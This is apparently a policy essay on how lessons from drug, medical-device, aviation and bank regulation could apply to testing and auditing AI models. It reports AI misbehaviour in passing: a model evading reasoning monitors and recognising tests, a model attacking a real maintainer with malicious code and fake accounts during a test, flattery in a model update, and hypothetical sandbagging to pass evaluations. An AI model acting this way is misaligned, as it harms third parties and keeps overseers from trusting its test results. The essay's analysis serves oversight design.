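Stricter rules for accelerated approval would not affect many of the approvals that rely on surrogate endpoints. Most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints, according to a study described in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

### Widening access to AI in stages

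AI developers already widen access in stages, which is probably the easiest part of drug testing to copy. OpenAI, for example, reviews models before staff use and again before release, and it gave GPT-5.6 a limited release in June.

But OpenAI runs these reviews itself, whereas a drug sponsor needs the FDA's permission to begin and must write down what it will measure. Nobody published what finding during GPT-5.6's limited release would have stopped the wider release. A regulator could require developers to state before each stage what they will measure, how many people will get access and what result would halt the rollout.

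The order of the stages is harder to copy. Phase 1 trials are small because the volunteers bear most of the risk. An AI company's first stage may also involve a small group, its own staff, but it could be the most dangerous stage for loss of control because staff may use the model on the company's own systems. If a stage goes badly, a developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights.

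Early users also need to resemble later ones. The FDA wants trial participants to reflect the people who will take the drug, including in age and severity of disease. Security specialists who try a model for two weeks will reveal little about how a lonely teenager might use it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers test models against an imagined typical adult and so miss harms to children and older people. One of its examples is a voice assistant that in 2021 told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug.

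### A trial with 153 novices

Randomised trials can show whether a model helps people do something dangerous that they couldn't do without it, which tests of the model alone can't. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models could help beginners in a real laboratory.

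The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers had registered the primary endpoint, completing three core tasks, in advance.

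Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though this difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

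This doesn't show that the models were safe. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. With the error rates from the heart drug example, detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 425 people per group.

In a drug trial, the sponsor has to show an effect, because a false positive can put a useless drug on sale. In a trial of whether an AI model gives dangerous assistance, the worse error is a false negative, which misses a real effect. A developer that ran a small, careless trial would probably find no significant effect and could then call its model safe.

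A regulator could avoid this by requiring the developer to show that any effect is below a preset limit. The FDA does something similar in non-inferiority trials, where a sponsor must show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. The pooled estimate is informative under that test because it makes a more than 2.6-fold improvement unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, though it can't rule out a doubling.

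Success in the laboratory is itself a surrogate, because regulators want to prevent outbreaks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. Nobody can run a trial to check that link. Computer-based tasks are a more distant surrogate. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. A regulator with only those results would have expected far more success in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

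The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, far less than a pivotal drug trial, but it needed four people's dedicated work for over a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each new model in between. It limits this proposal to releases that developers can largely reverse, since they may need to tighten safeguards after a trial finds a problem.

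### Harms that trials can't count

Drug trials work partly because most of the harms they look for are common enough to detect with ordinary statistics, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million AI conversations would probably not appear in a trial with a few thousand users.

Drug harms also tend to be independent, in that one patient's liver damage doesn't cause another's. But a user who finds a way around an AI model's safeguards can post it online, so a very rare harm could become common within days.

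The way the FDA weighs benefits against risks is also harder to copy for AI. The FDA can approve a toxic cancer drug because the patients who take the risk may live longer. A virus engineered with an AI model's help would kill people who had never used the model, so a trial that measured benefits and harms only among users would leave out most of the victims.

### Evaluation awareness

An AI model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use if it recognises that it is being tested, whereas a patient's liver works the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*.

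OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in his review, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. But if the newer model recognises tests more often, an equal score is weaker evidence that it behaves equally well outside them.

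The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) examined a test the institute ran on Claude Mythos 5 in July, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A belief that the target was fictional therefore doesn't easily explain the attacks, unless the model disbelieved the testers.

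Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. We can't tell from the attack rate alone whether they behave better or are just better at spotting tests.

Patients in drug trials sometimes work out from a drug's effects that they are not on the placebo, which may change how they perform, for instance in a test of how far they can walk in six minutes. The FDA's draft warns that this can make even a randomised trial unusable as evidence of effectiveness. An AI model may similarly recognise that it is being tested, and if it probably did, a reassuring result should count for little. An alarming result should still count, because a model that misbehaves even after recognising a test is unlikely to behave better when unobserved.

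Testers can make their scenarios harder to distinguish from real use by giving a model real tools and internet access, but this also lets the model affect real people. The maintainer in the July incident, unlike a volunteer in a Phase 1 trial, had not agreed to take part.

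## Medical devices: comparison with earlier products and pre-agreed changes

Most new medical devices reach American patients without a clinical trial of their own. Manufacturers usually compare their device with one already on sale, and makers of AI devices can also ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. Both ideas are tempting for AI models because developers may update a model several times in the months a full review would take.

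### Three routes to market

The FDA clears a device through the 510(k) route only if it finds that the device has the same intended use as an earlier device, called the predicate. The new device must also use the same technology as the predicate, or a different technology that raises no new kinds of safety question and performs as well in tests. Those tests often take place on a laboratory bench rather than in patients.

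A De Novo grant creates a new category of device, with "special controls" that later devices in the category must meet. Rivals can then cite the first device as a predicate. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (Shrestha, 2026) describes a De Novo grant for a system that examines images of burns and highlights areas unlikely to heal within 21 days. The FDA expects evidence that includes proof that users assess burns better with the software than without it.

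Premarket approval usually requires clinical trials and a factory inspection.

| Route | Authorised in 2025 | Share | FDA fee, fiscal 2027 | Recent review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 3,238 | 97.9% | $28,653 | About 156 days on average |
| De Novo | 27 | 0.8% | $191,020 | 328 and 485 days for two AI devices |
| Premarket approval | 41 | 1.2% | $636,732 | About 599 days on average |

The counts are from Emergo by UL's *US FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report Medical Device Regulatory Activities*, and the fees are from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. MedTech Dive (2026) reported the two averages, which cover the first half of 2026. A few very slow cases raised the average for premarket approval, which was about 402 days a year earlier.

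The fee is usually a small part of the cost of compliance. The Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care* puts the total at a few hundred thousand dollars for the simplest software 510(k) and tens of millions for a complex high-risk device that needs trials.

The table leaves out 2,210 supplements, which are approvals of changes to devices that already had premarket approval. The FDA authorised 54 supplements for every new premarket approval. An AI regulator that reviewed updates the same way would probably spend most of its time on them.

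### Predicate drift

Every comparison in a chain of predicates can be reasonable even if the newest device has little in common with the oldest. Suppose each device is 2% less durable than its predicate, a difference too small to notice. After 20 generations, the newest would be only 67% as durable as the first (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

In August 2010 DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, recalled its ASR hip implants, which about 93,000 patients worldwide had received. The implant's metal ball rubbed against its metal cup and shed particles that could damage the surrounding tissue. About one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. The FDA had cleared the version sold in the US, the ASR XL, without a clinical trial. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the chain of earlier products behind that clearance and found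 95 devices going back more than 50 years. Some were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because they failed so often. In 2016 the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips.

A voluntary recall doesn't stop manufacturers from citing a device as a predicate. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues, writing in *JAMA* in 2023, studied 156 510(k) devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I recalls are the most serious kind, for faults that could well cause severe injury or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely as similar predicates that had not been recalled to lead to a later device with a Class I recall. In the same issue, Everhart and colleagues studied about 35,000 cleared devices and also found more recalls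 among those whose predicates had recalls in progress.

Defenders of the 510(k) route reply that serious recalls are rare. Ralph Hall, a law professor, calculated that more than 99.5% of 510(k) submissions had not led to a Class I recall between 2005 and 2009. His figure is consistent with Kadakia's result, because an event can become six times as likely and still be rare. It also suggests that the FDA could fix much of the problem by discouraging bad predicates, without requiring a trial for every device.

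The FDA has mostly taken that approach. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which the agency had asked for advice, recommended replacing the 510(k) route because it was not designed to establish safety. The FDA kept the route. In 2023 it published non-binding draft guidance advising manufacturers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls.

### The evidence behind 1,614 AI devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) gives the total a year earlier as 1,451. About three quarters of the listed devices are for radiology. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* counts 1,553 entries with 510(k) numbers, 40 with De Novo numbers and 21 with premarket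 approval numbers.

Few of these devices have been through anything like a drug trial. A study summarised by IntuitionLabs found that, of 691 devices in an earlier version of the list, fewer than 2% cited a randomised trial and 5.8% had been recalled. The recall figure is hard to interpret because many of the devices were new, and when a radiologist misses a tumour with the software running, perhaps nobody will trace the mistake to the software.

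### What a change plan contains

AI devices change more often than hip implants, because their makers can retrain them on new data. The FDA accepted the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) and the statute. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan must contain:

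- a description of each change the manufacturer expects to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

A pre-agreed change plan can't change a device's intended use, and a device cleared through a 510(k) must remain equivalent to the earlier product it was compared with. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Guidance Eases Burden for AI-Enabled Medical Device Changes* (2025) reported that the FDA's guidance is aimed at iterative or minor changes. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule: high-risk systems that keep learning don't need another assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one.

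Most AI devices are still authorised without a change plan. Shrestha counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised from April to June 2026, and 12 of their records mention a plan, including one plan that the FDA had cleared earlier. A manufacturer without a plan can often use a shortened "special" 510(k) to change its own device. The median review took 29 days for a special 510(k) and 170.5 days for an ordinary one.

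UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, shows how narrow a plan can be. A doctor enters the rules for a patient's insulin, the patient reports blood glucose by typing or speaking, and the app calculates the next dose. The FDA cleared it in December 2025, after 85 days, as equivalent to an earlier insulin calculator. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable", though the company tested whether patients and doctors could use the app safely.

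UpDoc's plan lets the company add newly approved insulins, carbohydrate counting, other languages and new ways of importing data. Each update must pass every automated test, and imported readings must exactly match those entered by hand. The same inputs must always produce the same dose. The FDA (2025) warned in its clearance letter that changes that depart from the plan and could significantly affect safety need a new 510(k), and that releasing them without one would break the law.

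### Generative models in medicine

The company describes UpDoc as the first cleared device with a language model that talks to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. But in September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. The decision summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* infers from the public documents that the conversation happens around a fixed dosing protocol. If so, the FDA probably judged the dosing calculator and treated the conversation as a way of entering data.

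In August 2026 the agency asked for views on how to regulate generative devices. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, isn't official guidance. One idea in the paper is to assess devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first with standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour and then with real cases. The real cases could come from "shadow deployment", for example, in which the device runs in a clinic without affecting anyone's care.

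The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that earlier FDA guidance offered a similar trade, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it. A pilot called TEMPO already goes further by letting Limbic offer therapy through an AI voice agent before authorisation while the company collects data on how well it works.

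Many of these devices will depend on a model that another company can change. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that an update to that model might change what the device refuses to discuss or how it formats an answer. The FDA would still hold the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product. The agency suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models, and asks how manufacturers should detect updates. A contract that freezes the model version would be the simplest answer, but the developer may not want to keep an old version running for years.

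### When a changed aircraft must meet new standards

The FAA has a more explicit rule about changes. A manufacturer that alters an approved aircraft design must normally meet the standards in force when it applies for the change. The main exception is that changes that are not "significant" can meet older standards. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

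The FAA must consider each change together with earlier relevant ones, which limits the kind of drift that happened with hip implants. But even after a significant change, the manufacturer can keep using older standards for unaffected parts, or where the new standards would be impractical or add little safety. These exceptions can keep old designs in use for decades. For example, Boeing got the 737 MAX certified in 2017 under a type certificate from 1967.

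An AI regulator could copy the test about assumptions. If officials had approved a chatbot on the assumption that a person reads each answer before acting on it, connecting the chatbot to a company's servers would be a significant change even if the weights stayed the same. Copying the exceptions for older standards would be riskier, because tests for AI models become outdated much faster than rules about aircraft doors.

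### A new model as equivalent to the last

Developers release new models largely because they are more capable, so a regulator couldn't require equal performance on everything. It could ask whether the new model is at least as safe, by comparing:

- how well each model does at hacking and dangerous biology with its safeguards removed
- how often each model's safeguards stop a determined user
- how often each model deceives people or exceeds its permissions when working as an agent
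- how often monitors catch such behaviour

The first measure would cause the most trouble. A model that gets better at finding bugs in its customers' software also gets better at finding them in other people's. Many new models would fail the comparison because of an improvement that customers wanted, and officials would have to decide whether stronger safeguards offset the added risk.

Anthropic made something close to a predicate argument in June, when it reported that eight other models could produce the same exploit as Fable. The argument is fair if one of those models has published weights, since blocking a new model does little good when criminals can already download an equivalent. It is weaker if the other models run on their developers' servers, where a regulator could restrict them too. If regulators accepted it as a general rule, developers could also use the first dangerous model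 on the market to justify all the later ones.

Drift would be faster with AI models than with hip implants. If a regulator allowed each model to be up to 10% more capable than its predecessor, the eighth successor could be more than twice as capable as the original (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). The regulator could prevent this by comparing every version with the last one it had fully reviewed.

### A change plan for a hosted model

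Suppose a regulator has fully reviewed a model that runs on its developer's servers. With its safeguards removed, the model solved 80 of 400 hacking tasks, or 20%. The developer and the regulator might agree on this plan:

| Permitted update | Tests before release | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained safety classifier | 10,000 known attacks, and a week of attempts by outside testers | Blocks at least 99% of known attacks; testers find no general way around it |
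| Fine-tuning for tone, format or a new language | Hacking, biology and refusal tests in every supported language | Refusals of dangerous requests fall by no more than 1 percentage point |
| A new tool from an agreed list, such as a calendar | 3,000 simulated tasks with the tool connected | No action beyond the user's permissions |
| A compressed, cheaper version | All the tests above | All the limits above |

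An update that used a new base model or extensive further training in coding would need full review whatever its scores. Any update that solved more than 25% of the hacking tasks would also need full review. If three updates in a row scored 22%, 24% and 26%, the third would need full review even though it scored only two points higher than the second.

The number of tasks matters as much as the limit. A model with a true success rate of 26% would have about a one-in-three chance of solving 25% or less of 400 randomly chosen tasks and so avoiding review. If the developer could try three times with fresh tasks, the chance of avoiding review at least once would be about 70%. With 4,000 tasks and one attempt, the chance would be about 8%. The plan should therefore fix the number of attempts and require the developer to report all of them.

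Because the model is hosted, the developer can also give each update to 1% of users first and restore the old version within hours if something goes wrong.

### Changes the plan would miss

A plan can only include tests for problems that somebody has thought of. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage bad ideas. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

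Small changes to a model can also have effects unrelated to their purpose. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give harmful answers about 20% of the time to a set of selected questions that had nothing to do with code. UpDoc's plan avoids this problem because the company can add Spanish to the app without changing the dosing calculation. A language model has no separate part like this, so fine-tuning it for a new language could weaken its refusals or change how it behaves as an agent.

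Some abilities may also appear suddenly. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and the model must get every one right. If its success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 12% to 36%. Tests of single steps would show only a modest improvement, so the plan should include tests of whole attacks too.

Hidden abilities are harder to deal with. An update might make a model better at both hacking and recognising tests. If the model then held back during testing, its score could stay at 20% and the update would pass. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this problem. Testers could fine-tune a copy of the model on similar tasks to draw out its full ability, but they couldn't be sure they had succeeded. So the plan should also require full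 review after certain kinds or amounts of training, even if the scores barely change.

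## Who does the checking

Reviewers of drugs, aircraft, medical devices and banks rely mostly on evidence from the firm under review. They differ in who employs them, what they can see and who can overrule them.

| Checker | Who pays | Who can overrule whom | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug reviewers | Taxpayers and applicants, through the agency | Senior FDA officials can overrule reviewers; the company can appeal | Results for each patient, trial sites, factories |
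| Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Boeing | The FAA can reject or take back any finding; Boeing's managers control careers | Whatever their colleagues show them |
| European notified bodies | The manufacturer, which chooses the body | The body can refuse or withdraw a certificate; national authorities can remove the body's status | Technical files, quality records, the factory |
| Examiners inside large US banks | Banks, through compulsory payments to the agency | The agency can order a bank to change; senior officials decide when | Nearly all books and records |

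The FDA gets the results for each patient as well as the company's summary, so its statisticians can rerun the analysis. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, went through patient files from a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and found heart problems that he thought the investigators had wrongly left out. A team at Duke University later re-examined the cases and largely confirmed the original result. Both checks required the individual records. Senior officials can overrule the reviewers, as they did when they approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab despite objections from the FDA's statisticians.

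Notified bodies compete for customers. In their best-known failure, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. TÜV announced its visits in advance, so the company had time to hide the silicone. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the company's implants. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test samples.

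Bank examiners see far more. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has long stationed teams inside the largest national banks, where they can read internal reports and question staff as decisions are made. Even with close access, supervisors don't always get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

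### The 737 MAX

The FAA has relied on private engineers for most of its history. It used to choose individual engineers at manufacturers to make findings on its behalf. It now authorises companies to run their own units of such employees, under a system called Organization Designation Authorization. At the time of the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus began selling a more efficient version of its A320. By changing the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, Boeing could keep the 1967 type certificate and let airlines use pilots who already flew the older model. Boeing had a strong reason to keep retraining short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

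The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The first version activated only when the g-force and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air were both high, and it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 test pilots found a similar handling problem at low speed. Boeing dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS now relied on one angle sensor at a time, and it could activate again after the pilots corrected it. Two activations could move the tail almost as far as it would go.

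Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a Boeing simulator session in 2012, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. Investigators for the House transportation committee found that Boeing hadn't told the FAA about this test result.

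The FAA knew that MCAS existed, and some of its flight-test staff knew about the bigger tail movement. But Boeing didn't update the safety assessment it had given the agency, which still described the 0.6-degree version. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed believed that MCAS activated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked that group to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

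On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times, until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people aboard. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if MCAS wasn't fixed. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 and MCAS activated. The pilots cut the electric power to the stabilizer in the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but couldn't move it by hand at that speed. They restored the power and MCAS activated again. The crash killed 157 people, which brought the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

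Indonesian investigators identified nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor and mistakes by the airline's mechanics and crew. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to assess it, partly because Boeing had scattered the information across many documents. The House committee (2020) blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also published a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents in the Boeing unit reported undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group, and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

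Delegation was only part of the problem. Even if FAA staff had done all the work themselves, they could have approved MCAS if Boeing had given them an outdated description of it. But delegation left fewer FAA engineers who could have noticed that the description was outdated, and the Boeing staff who stood in for them depended on Boeing for their pay.

### The defence of delegation

In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do the delegated work itself. It would also struggle to hire people who knew an aircraft as well as the engineers who designed it. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective, and that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer.

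The safety record is also very good. The larger American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. That record excludes both MAX crashes, because the airlines were foreign, and it is due in large part to pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control. It shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but not that delegation made it safer.

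Congress kept the system but tightened it through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information such as changes to software like MCAS. The Act lets the FAA approve individual members of a company's unit, bans interference with their work and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. For critical systems, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the findings. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make retaliation harder, but that retaliation was still possible.

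Boeing still holds its delegated authority in 2026, under a three-year renewal that began in June 2025. The FAA stopped it from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the agency began letting Boeing issue these certificates again every other week.

AI developers already do most of their own checking, as Boeing did. Unlike Boeing's checkers, their safety staff don't act on behalf of any authority, and no authority can take over the checking.

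### Government testers

CAISI could become that authority, but it would need to grow a lot. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI could pay technical experts more than the usual government limits. Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has been much better funded, at about £66 million a year, and has more than 100 technical staff.

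Both institutes depend on voluntary access, which can include internal documents and the model's written reasoning. But a developer can decide what to share for each release. After the Fable order, it may hesitate to share much with CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes making CAISI's evaluation compulsory before release. In a commentary with the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under this proposal, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore not delay releases, but it might not finish its tests. Although the proposal would not require approval before release, it would still improve on voluntary testing because officials would see every covered model.

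OpenAI also proposes that private auditors check each large developer every year. Khan notes that they would mainly check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. She suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier developers. OpenAI proposes overriding state laws, which Khan warns against doing before the federal evaluators have working methods. The June House draft would override state laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

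### What private auditors can see

Most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Developers often chose what evaluators could test and publish. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, so that people who read an audit know how much it could have missed:

| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost | What it could miss |
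|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that are hard to draw out; systems nobody mentioned; practice that differs from the documents |
| 2 | Months | Partial access to the model's internals; training and decision records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
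| 3 | Years | Full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable in January 2026, and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of that year. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. The cost estimates are very rough guesses, but even several million dollars is little for a company that spends over $1 billion a year on research. The lack of trained auditors and of secure ways to share secrets is a bigger obstacle.

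At level 1 the auditor mostly relies on the company's description of what it has built, much as the FAA group that approved the MAX training did. An auditor at level 2 would check that the model it tested is the one customers use. It would have a reasonable chance of catching a change like the enlargement of MCAS, but a company trying to hide something could probably still succeed.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of one model can be misleading about the company as a whole. A developer may have a carefully guarded public chatbot and an internal agent with much broader permissions, and will find it easier to show auditors the chatbot. The researchers therefore propose that auditors also examine how the developer uses its computing power and makes decisions.

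They prefer private auditors under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with new models, and because private auditing spreads power over AI among more institutions. They would add a body to inspect the auditors, like the one Congress created for accounting firms after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large fees for consulting as well as auditing. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, note that AI evaluators may face the same conflict of interest when they sell services to developers. Some evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independence, including rules on access, payment that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside.

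Evaluators can have career ties to developers as well as financial ones, because people in this small field move between evaluators, governments and developers. The contributor notes in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's AI law, show that since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state's emergency services office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but they also give evaluators a reason not to annoy developers they might later work for.

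### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. This could solve the timing problem, since an evaluator who works there every day can ask about a training run before it finishes.

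Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to bank supervisors because the law requires banks to admit supervisors. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that if Anthropic's funders paid them as much as the company's engineers earn, the evaluators would have a financial stake in the company, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would soon apply for jobs there.

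METR has a partial answer, because its policy is not to take payment from AI companies for evaluations. Karpf's point about authority still applies. Anthropic can end the arrangement, and an embedded evaluator who finds a serious problem has no power to make the company stop. The evaluator could still resign and tell the public, if the contract allowed it. This would be a serious threat to a company that sells itself on safety, but less of one to a company that cares less about its reputation.

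*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned congressional plan from November 2026, would have government employees do the checking. These federal examiners would have full access to the facilities and models of the most advanced developers. Within six months, security agencies, health agencies and national laboratories would write a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. The examiners would then test whether each model's safeguards matched its level while the developer was still building it. They would look only at national security, not at content moderation or business decisions.

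The plan models its examiners on those in banking and nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. AI examiners would probably need to rotate sooner, given the difference in pay between them and the developer's staff. The plan also doesn't specify whether an examiner could halt a training run or block a release. That matters because examiners can find problems without getting them fixed in time, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors. The plan's biggest advantage over Anthropic's arrangement is that a developer couldn't ask the examiners to leave.

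### Licensed verifiers and an industry regulator

Two other designs would leave the checking to private organisations but back it with law. *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, would have the government license independent verification organisations to assess the largest developers' safety frameworks, governance and risk monitoring. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, these assessments would cover roughly five companies, while a wider group of large developers would need only an ordinary annual audit.

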